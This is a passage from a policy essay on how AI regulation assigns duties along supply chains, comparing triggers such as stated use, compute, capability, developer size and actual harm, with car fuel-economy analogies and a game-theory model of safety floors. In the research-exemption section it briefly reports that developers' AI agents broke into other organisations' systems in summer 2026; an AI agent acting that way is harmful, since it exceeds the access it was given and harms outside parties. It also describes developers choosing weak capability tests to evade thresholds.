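The four modules would count as one high-risk system. A fifth module that only emails applicants to confirm receipt could stay outside it, but probably not if it also recorded how quickly each applicant replied and passed this to the sorting module. The agent that decides by itself to rank candidates is still a difficult case, because paragraph 75 refers to an *intended* high-risk purpose.

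These paragraphs also affect suppliers who aren't trying to avoid the rules. BSA objects that a company could make a low-risk component and then face high-risk duties because another firm built it into a hiring tool. For example, a company that sells software for reading scanned documents to libraries, accountants and personnel departments can't control what a recruitment firm connects to that software. BSA argues that Article 25 already assigns responsibility to whoever creates the high-risk use, and that sharing it with the supplier would leave regulators unsure whom to hold accountable.

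BSA is right about the wording of paragraph 90, where the Commission writes that the component itself "will still be classified as high-risk". Paragraph 75 is less of a concern because it classifies the combination, whose natural provider is the firm that assembled it and sells it under its own name. The maker of the document reader also has no hiring purpose to assess when it puts the reader on sale. The Commission could answer most of BSA's objection by stating that an independent supplier doesn't become a provider because of what a customer builds, and owes only the help described in Article 25(4).

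That clarification would have to exclude firms that split a product on purpose. If one company designs the four modules to work together, or sells them through sister companies, it has chosen the combined purpose and shouldn't be able to claim that each module is harmless. BSA also complains that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no clear limits and could extend to a whole business process. The draft is indeed unclear on this point, especially for firms whose software connects to an office's other software.

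It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a product with many parts, even when every supplier behaves well. The appliedAI Institute describes a recruitment platform with a core from one vendor, modules from others and a language model plug-in that the employer built itself. It advises documenting how the operator has drawn the system's boundaries and checking that the contracts clearly set out who has which duties.

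CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one firm's program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and another firm's program to set the sensitivity of ward alarms based on that estimate. The first firm retrains its program on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what the scores mean. The ward alarms may then become less reliable, although nobody has changed them. The update can fall within the limits that the first firm declared in advance, so it need not count as a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem.

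### The case for putting duties on deployers

Some people conclude from such examples that the organisation using the system should have most of the duties. In *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, BSA argues that deployers are generally best placed to know how they use a system, whether that matches its intended use, how people oversee it and what users complain about. Model developers usually don't know these things. BSA compares this with privacy laws that treat controllers differently from firms that process data on their instructions.

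BSA's members sell software to deployers, so the group has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is good. The same assistant might tidy the wording of a job advertisement at one company and eliminate 400 of 500 applicants at another. At most, the supplier can see the text passing through its servers. It doesn't know whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications, or whether the employer has been hiring from only one part of town.

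Duties on deployers would also remove much of vendors' reason to present specialised tools as general-purpose. As under New York City's hiring law, an employer would have the same duties with a specialised tool as with a general assistant, so a vendor couldn't spare its customers those duties by describing its product more vaguely. The AI Act gives deployers duties too, but only if the system is high-risk, which depends on its intended purpose. According to Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, follow the provider's instructions and report serious incidents.

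Employers often can't do the work. BSA accepts that deployers typically lack insight into how a developer trained a tool. An employer with 20 applicants a year has too few to find out whether the tool ranks women lower than men with the same experience, and it couldn't repair the model anyway. If 300 employers buy the same tool, they would have to test one model 300 times, whereas the vendor could test it once on far more CVs. Small employers may also ignore the rule, as many New York employers may have done.

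Meyers and colleagues, whose project received support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, would divide responsibility differently before and after a product goes on sale. Before the sale, they think it makes sense to hold one firm mainly responsible, such as the provider of the finished system, so that several firms don't repeat the same work. After the sale, when unforeseen harm appears, every firm involved should have to share the information the others need to fix it, instead of shifting the blame. The Act falls short because it doesn't require providers of ordinary general-purpose models and the firms that build on them to tell each other about serious incidents. But Meyers and colleagues also want the AI Office to clarify what suppliers owe, since vague duties may discourage them from offering useful components.

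*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 law article, builds on four principles for allocating duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the hiring case, these principles would place duties on different firms. The employer controls the use and benefits from it, while the firm selling the assistant can foresee the use and also earns money from it. The company that trained the underlying model is the most capable of changing how the model treats CVs. If a rule places all the duties on one firm, that firm will have some duties that another could carry out better.

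### A model in which a weak rule reduces safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to ask what happens when a rule applies only to the firm that adapts a general model. A generalist first develops the technology and raises its safety from zero to a level b0. A specialist then adapts it for a particular field and raises safety further, to b1. Buyers pay r for each unit of final safety, and the generalist receives a share d of that revenue. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so the profits are

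generalist: d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

specialist: (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

where c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each firm. A regulator can set a floor, a minimum level of safety, for one firm or both.

Suppose that r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist moves last, so the calculation starts with its choice. Another unit of safety earns it 0.5 and costs it 2 × (b1 − b0), so it adds 0.25 to whatever level the generalist provides. The generalist knows this, so it expects each unit it contributes to raise the final level by one unit. Each unit earns it 0.5 and costs it 2 × b0, so it also contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

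Now the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach a safety level of 0.45. The product was already safer than that, but the generalist can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.45 alone. The generalist receives half of 0.45, which is 0.225, and has no costs, so it is better off than before. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.0225, so it stays in business. The rule lowers final safety from 0.5 to 0.45.

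The same thing happens with any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. A generalist that contributes nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds its original 0.1875 only when the floor is above 0.375. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor above 0.5 exceeds the level the firms would have chosen, so it can only raise safety. At 0.6, for example, the specialist working alone would receive 0.3 and spend 0.36, so the generalist contributes about 0.05, just enough for the specialist to break even.

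| Floor for specialist | Floor for generalist | b0 | Final safety b1 | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 | None | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

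Setting a floor of 0.25 for the generalist, alongside the specialist's floor of 0.45, restores the original result. A floor of 0.2 for the generalist would also be enough, because a generalist that stopped at 0.2 would earn 0.185, slightly less than the 0.1875 it gets by contributing 0.25.

The last row comes from Laufer and colleagues, who use it to show that stricter rules can benefit both firms. Each firm would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do it. Once the generalist has invested more, the specialist does best by returning to its smaller investment. Regulatory floors for both firms hold them both to the larger investments. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

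### How far the result extends

In the paper's example, the firms bargain over how to share revenue after the regulator announces the rule, and they choose the split that gives them the largest total profit. With a floor of 0.49 for the specialist, they give the generalist 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%. The generalist then contributes 0.245, almost as much as without the rule, and safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. The specialist's profit falls to zero.

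Bargaining therefore softens the effect. Under the same bargaining rule, the floor of 0.45 still lowers safety to 0.45, but the generalist contributes 0.225 instead of nothing. The range of floors that backfire shrinks to roughly 0.44 to 0.5, because with lower floors the firms do better by agreeing on a share that keeps the generalist investing fully.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split of revenue that gives both firms a share, some safety floor backfires by reducing safety. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the generalist gets a larger share. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, varying the two firms' floors and the revenue split. Under all three bargaining rules they compared, floors backfired when they were just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. The firms' total profit was highest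 with floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist. In a separate example with one generalist and three specialists, a floor for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields and in total.

In the model, a general developer invests too little because someone else has to meet the standard. The model doesn't show that developers relabel their products, because the generalist and the specialist have fixed roles, the regulator always knows which is which, and neither can avoid a minimum standard by describing its product differently. The paper is therefore not evidence that use-based rules push firms towards general-purpose AI.

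Its assumptions also limit how well it applies to hiring. Buyers in the model pay more for a safer product, so the firms invest in safety even without a rule. Many employers who buy hiring software may not pay extra for fairness to the people they reject. If buyers paid nothing for safety, the firms would provide none without a rule, and no floor could reduce it. The floor is also a measurable level of safety, whereas most high-risk duties under the AI Act concern procedures such as documentation, testing and oversight. No regulator knows how fair hiring tools would have been without the Act, so none can tell whether a requirement is in the range that backfires.

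The model is still useful for judging who should have duties. It suggests that a modest rule for specialists could do harm, and it gives a reason to put duties on the general developer too. The Act does place duties on providers of AI models, but these mostly concern documentation, copyright and large-scale risks. For fairness in hiring, the general developer is close to the model's case with no floor, and the exception in Article 25(2) also lets the seller of a general system withhold help.

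The paper doesn't explore a possible link between the specialist's profits and reframing. In the example with equal shares, the floor of 0.45 cuts the specialist's profit from 0.1875 to 0.0225, while the generalist gains. The model allows the specialist only to comply or leave the market. A real firm could also start selling a general assistant, and this change in profits might give it a reason to.

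## Choosing a trigger: use, compute, capability, developer or outcome

The safety-floor model leaves out the possibility that a firm will redesign its product to escape a rule. Carmakers have done this, and economists have measured the effect. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, so cars are the best guide to what firms do when a small design change moves a product into a category with looser rules.

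### The car that counted as a truck

Around 2000, American fuel economy rules required a maker's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon and its light trucks only 20.7, according to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*. Chrysler built the PT Cruiser, a small family car, on the platform of the Dodge Neon, but gave it a flat rear floor and removable seats, so it counted as a truck. Under the federal definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007), a vehicle could qualify if its owner could remove the seats with simple tools and leave a flat surface running to the back.

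The PT Cruiser did 27 miles per gallon, slightly worse than the car standard and far better than the truck standard. Counting it as a truck raised the truck average and made room for less efficient vehicles. A Sierra Club campaigner told CBS that each PT Cruiser let the company sell one more "giant gas guzzler". Regulators average fuel used per mile, so a PT Cruiser and a truck that does about 16.8 miles per gallon together meet the truck standard of 20.7. Five PT Cruisers make room for about three of the 15-mile-per-gallon vehicles that CBS mentions.

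Yew and colleagues say Chrysler escaped the Environmental Protection Agency's requirements with the PT Cruiser, but Maynard (2000), in *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser*, reported at its launch that the agency still held it to the emissions rules for cars. Yew and colleagues also say that Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the seats to avoid a tax. That description better fits Ford's Transit Connect vans, on which an American appeals court ruled in 2019 that Ford owed the higher truck duty.

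Maynard inferred that truck status was one of Chrysler's aims, which is probably right, though buyers also like removable seats. Chrysler also announced a convertible version for 2004, which a US official said could make the fuel rules harder to meet, according to Work Truck's *Chrysler to Build PT Cruiser Convertible in 2004*. The company evidently cared about the truck label, but not enough to give up a model it expected to sell.

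Regulators closed the loophole in 2006 (Mayne, 2006, *CAFE Changes Stir Debate*). The road safety agency NHTSA explained in a letter that a vehicle using the flat-floor route would also need three rows of seats as standard. But the old test remained available for vehicles made before model year 2012, more than a decade after the PT Cruiser went on sale. The new boundary also created an incentive to fit four-wheel drive. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that, from model year 2011, lighter sport utility vehicles count as cars if they have two-wheel drive but can still count as trucks if they have four-wheel drive.

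### Japanese cars and weight steps

Japan sets fuel economy targets that fall in steps as a car gets heavier. Under the older schedule, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for one at 1,520 kg. A maker could get the lower target for a 1,500 kg car by adding 20 kg, but adding another 50 kg brought no further reduction.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, showed that makers responded by adding weight. In the 2014 working paper of the same title, they counted how many versions of new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 a year, fell into each 10 kg weight band. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps to estimate how many versions would have sat at each step without the rule. From 2001 to 2008, the 1,520 kg step had 285 more versions than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the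 expected number. Across all the steps, they estimate that makers increased the weight of about 10% of versions, by 110 kg on average.

Two further findings make it hard to explain the pattern by buyers' tastes. When the government introduced a schedule with steps at different weights in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps. The same reform offered buyers a subsidy for each model that beat its target. Most ordinary cars that qualified had become both heavier and more efficient, while Japan's tiny "kei" cars, whose targets barely change with weight, mostly became more efficient and slightly lighter.

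The 10% is a share of versions, not of cars sold, because the data have no sales figures. Ito and Sallee treat it as a share of sales, so their estimate that the added weight leads to about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars is rough.

Weight steps also had the benefit of evening out the difficulty of compliance, since a single target for all cars is much harder for a large car to meet. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that the weight-based rule was cheaper than a flat standard without credit trading, but twice as expensive as a flat standard that let makers trade credits.

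Rewriting a product description costs almost nothing, unlike adding 110 kg to a car, so AI developers would probably move across the boundary of a use-based rule at least as readily as carmakers move across that of a weight-based one. These moves will be harder to detect, because inspectors can weigh a car but have no measure of how general a product is.

### Five triggers compared

| Trigger | What it covers | Cheapest way out | What developers gain by building |
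|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Products sold for a listed purpose | Describe the product broadly | General assistants, or tools just off the list |
| Training compute | Models above a set number of operations | Train a small model on a large one's output | Efficient models |
| Capability | Models that reach a set score | Choose weak tests or weak conditions | Models whose skills appear only after adaptation |
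| Developer | Everything a large company makes | Split the company or buy from a smaller one | Nothing in particular |
| Actual use or harm | Products that people use for a listed purpose, or that hurt someone | Keep no records | Products that run on customers' own machines |

### Compute

California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 is subject to heavier duties in Europe but falls below the American thresholds.

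Outsiders can check a developer's compute figures, but Meyers and colleagues point out that a compute trigger leads firms and authorities to spend effort counting operations instead of examining the risk, and that some of that effort will go into gaming the count. A small model trained on a large model's output may also inherit many of its dangers while staying far below the threshold. The European Commission treats the small model as part of the large one if the same provider made both, but not if another company did the training. The bill, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models trained on a large model's output if they cost more than $5 million to produce.

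In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They stayed below that figure because of efficiency, not because Anthropic was avoiding a threshold. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute the models needed. Avoidance would look like the Japanese data, where models cluster just under the threshold because developers held them there.

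Efficiency gains make the threshold obsolete even if every developer is honest. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 takes 10^26 in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. The law would cover the 2025 model but miss an equally capable one built in 2027.

A compute threshold doesn't push developers towards general-purpose AI. The American laws apply only to general models, so if anything they give developers a slight reason to specialise. They also don't address unfairness in how job applicants are ranked.

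### Capability

Measuring what a model can do is a better guide to its danger than counting operations, but the developer usually has a lot of control over the test. Wang and colleagues explain why this control matters more for general models. Evaluators of a system with one task know what it should do and which inputs it will get, and others can repeat their test. For a general model, they rely on sets of standard questions that are often very different from real work. The same model can also behave very differently after further training or with different instructions, so a developer can test it in its weakest form.

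Selective testing works even when every individual test is fair. Suppose that a rule covers any model that solves at least 50 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, and that a certain model solves 52% of such tasks on average. Chance alone gives it about a 31% probability of scoring 49 or less on a single test. If the developer runs five tests with fresh tasks and reports the lowest score, the probability rises to about 84%. (The figures are invented.)

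A rule can limit this by fixing the number of runs in advance, letting an outside tester choose the tasks and counting the best result. Testers then have to keep the tasks secret and replace them as models improve, which is expensive. Without a cheap first screen, authorities would also have to test every model to learn which ones the rule covers. Compute is useful as that screen, even if it is a poor final test.

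Meyers and colleagues expect the EU's compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, because so few companies might build the riskiest models that the office can examine each one. They contrast this with merger control, where simple turnover thresholds remain useful because mergers happen throughout the economy. Hiring software is more like mergers, since an authority couldn't run its own capability tests on every product that might rank applicants.

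### Developer

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and much of it goes into experiments rather than the final training run, which is one reason to look at a company's total effort instead of at one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the company because the danger depends on the whole organisation, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. A trigger such as yearly research spending also changes more slowly than models do, and it spares small firms. Governments already regulate banks and insurers as companies, on top of rules for their products.

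California's law partly follows this approach. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose yearly revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Size thresholds also change behaviour, though not always. Ito and Sallee cite a study showing that American livestock farms shrank to stay below a threshold for stricter federal rules, and suggestive evidence that firms did the same to avoid financial reporting requirements. Another study found that polluting firms moved to unregulated counties, but found no sign that they stayed small to escape the Clean Air Act. An AI company could avoid a size threshold by outsourcing research to a partner or leaving a risky release to a smaller firm. Counting affiliates towards the threshold prevents the simplest form of avoidance.

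A developer trigger works well against reframing. A company above the threshold gains nothing by calling a hiring tool an assistant, because its duties apply to all its products. But the software firm that sells the ranking tool is probably far too small to meet a threshold written for frontier developers, and a threshold low enough to include it would also include thousands of firms whose software harms nobody.

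Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold. It is imperfect, but easier to measure than compute and harder to game, and risk grows with the number of people exposed. For hiring tools, the threshold would have to count applicants, because 300 recruiters may use a product that assesses half a million people.

### Actual use or harm

A rule could apply only when someone uses a product for a listed purpose or when the product causes harm, regardless of its label or design. A firm would then gain nothing by describing its product vaguely.

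The problem with using outcomes as a trigger is that they can be hard to detect. Suppose a tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women. An investigator would need about 1,450 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Few individual employers have that many applicants for comparable jobs, and unless the law requires them to keep records, they can make the gap even harder to detect by keeping none.

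A remedy after the fact also comes too late for the people already rejected. It deters a small supplier less than a large one, because a firm with few assets can't pay large damages. Blame is also hard to assign. Wang and colleagues observe that courts don't usually hold telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone, and that liability generally depends on whether the maker could foresee the harm. American product liability law can hold everyone in the supply chain responsible and let them argue over who pays. But a component's maker is usually liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. This test is harder to apply once another firm has retrained or adapted a model, because it becomes difficult to tell the component apart from the product.

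### Applications, supply chains and specialisation

Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on what systems do and its effects, and to use technical measures only as a last resort. They would allow a technical trigger if a rule on uses is impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. For example, people can make sexual deepfakes cheaply and spread them before anyone can remove them, so a rule requiring image generators to block them may be justified as well as penalties for their makers. Another example is catastrophic misuse, because remedies after a disaster do little good. They don't think unfair hiring needs a technical trigger, since existing law deals with hiring decisions.

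Meyers and colleagues start from the principle that the law shouldn't favour one technical or commercial arrangement over another without a good reason, such as clear accountability. The same protections should then apply whether an employer ranks applicants with a general assistant or a specialised tool. For hiring, this has much the same result as a rule on applications. But a rule on applications puts most of the responsibility on the firms closest to the use, while Meyers and colleagues want every firm in the supply chain to share information once the product is on sale.

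El-Mhamdi and colleagues think specialised systems are safer and that the law should favour them rather than stay neutral. They accept that a system trained on several kinds of data together can make smaller errors overall than separate systems trained on each kind. But combining the data also lets someone who plants false data in one place corrupt everything the system does.

Wang and colleagues' account of testing gives a better reason for some preference for specialised tools. If evaluators can check a CV ranker thoroughly but can't check an assistant for every use, a rule that treats the two alike will in practice be stricter for the CV ranker, because its faults can be found. Drafters can address this without favouring either design by requiring the same evidence about ranking from both. A provider that can't produce that evidence for its assistant would have to keep it out of hiring.

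### Where a research exemption should end

Whichever trigger lawmakers choose, they have to decide whether it covers research. The AI Act exempts systems and models that developers create and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A firm that tests its ranking feature on real applicants therefore can't rely on the testing exemption.

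An exemption based on purpose has the same weakness as any use-based trigger, because the developer declares the purpose. Courts can reject the declaration, but only after the work is done. Yew and colleagues mention American patent law, where several defendants lost after claiming that an exemption for experiments covered work that brought in money.

A drafter could instead make the exemption depend on containment, so that it applies only while the system affects nobody outside the study. This test is easier to check, and it would have ended the exemption when the developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. It wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, so the exemption should also require basic security from the start. University groups would find that requirement hardest to meet, because they rarely have security staff. Some useful studies of how people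 respond to AI can't take place in isolation, and for those a drafter could require approval by an ethics committee with the power to refuse.

### Choices for a drafter

The most direct way to counter reframing is to presume that a broadly capable product falls under the rule unless its provider excludes the listed uses in practice. The provider would have to block obvious attempts at those uses, act on misuse it discovers and stop its sales staff from demonstrating them. This goes further than paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, which appears to require only consistent wording.

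Much of the burden would fall on legitimate users. Suppose people send an assistant 100,000 requests about CVs in a month, and 5,000 come from recruiters ranking applicants. A filter that stops 90% of the recruiters' requests and mistakenly stops 10% of the rest would refuse 4,500 requests from recruiters and 9,500 from other people, most of them probably job seekers, so about two thirds of the refusals would be mistakes. Some providers would withdraw the product instead, as the maker of the therapy chatbot Ash did in Illinois. The presumption therefore makes most sense where the harm is serious and people have another way to get help.

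A rule can count observed use as well as stated use. If a provider's own records show that many customers use its product to rank applicants, the duties would apply even if its terms forbid that use. That provision alone would give providers a reason not to check, so the rule also has to require large providers to sample how customers use their products. The sample can be small. If 300 randomly chosen conversations include no ranking of applicants, the provider can be 95% confident that such conversations make up less than 1% of the total. But 1% of two million conversations a day is 20,000, so a threshold should refer to the number of such conversations as well as their share.

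Sampling requires a person or software to read customers' conversations, which contain CVs, medical questions and trade secrets. Sampling is also impossible for products that run entirely on the customer's machines, and a provider could move its product there to avoid the duty. For those products, the drafter would have to rely on the deployer.

Triggers can be combined with "and" or "or". California's heavier duties apply only to a large company with a model above the compute threshold, so a developer avoids them by falling short on either test. If the tests were joined by "or", a developer would have to fall short on both, but the rule would cover many more firms. For hiring, it is sensible to trigger oversight by either a stated purpose or substantial observed use. For dangers such as help with weapons, it is better to use either a large developer or a high capability score, since neither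 depends on what the developer says the product is for.

Each added trigger is another test for a small firm to check, and legal advice costs the same whether or not the trigger applies. Agents add to this burden. Meyers and colleagues expect a single agent to move in and out of the high-risk categories from one task to the next. Its provider might apply the strictest rules to everything to be safe, which would make the harmless tasks slower and more expensive.

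Duties can grow gradually instead of starting all at once. The Japanese steps show why this helps, and carmakers respond even to smaller steps. According to R&D World, Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers adjust cars to benefit from the rounding of fuel economy figures on labels. If the full duties cost €300,000 and start when a tool assesses 10,000 applicants a year, a vendor at 9,900 would pay €300,000 to take on 100 more. If the cost instead rose evenly from nothing at zero applicants to €300,000 at 20,000, those 100 would cost €1,500, and the vendor would have no reason to stop at 9,900.

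However, the vendor at 9,900 would already pay €148,500, whereas it would pay nothing under the step. Some duties, such as bias testing, are also useless if only partly done. A workable version would begin with registration and record-keeping, add testing as the numbers grow, and require outside audits only for the largest vendors.

A gradual rule doesn't remove the incentive, either. In 2006 the United States replaced its single truck standard with a target that depends on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its wheels. Mayne reports targets for 2011 of 28.6 miles per gallon for a small Suzuki and 21.8 for a large Chevrolet pickup. A slightly larger vehicle always gets a slightly easier target, even though no single point on the scale is worth aiming for. Ito and Sallee cite a simulation that predicted makers would respond to tighter standards largely by enlarging their vehicles.

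Finally, the law can require regular review of the list of uses and of any threshold. Wang and colleagues stress that this means checking whether the measure itself still works, not just raising a number. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. If American regulators had reviewed the definition of a light truck that often, the flat-floor test might not have lasted so long.

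Reviewing the rules often makes it harder for firms to plan and gives them more chances to lobby for exemptions. Japan has changed its fuel economy standards four times since 1979, and carmakers have had to redesign cars to meet the new ones. For AI, adding a use to the list can also disrupt people who already depend on a product. A school that has built its timetable around a tutoring assistant could lose it for months while the provider does the required tests. Additions to the list therefore need a transition period, during which the harm that prompted them continues.
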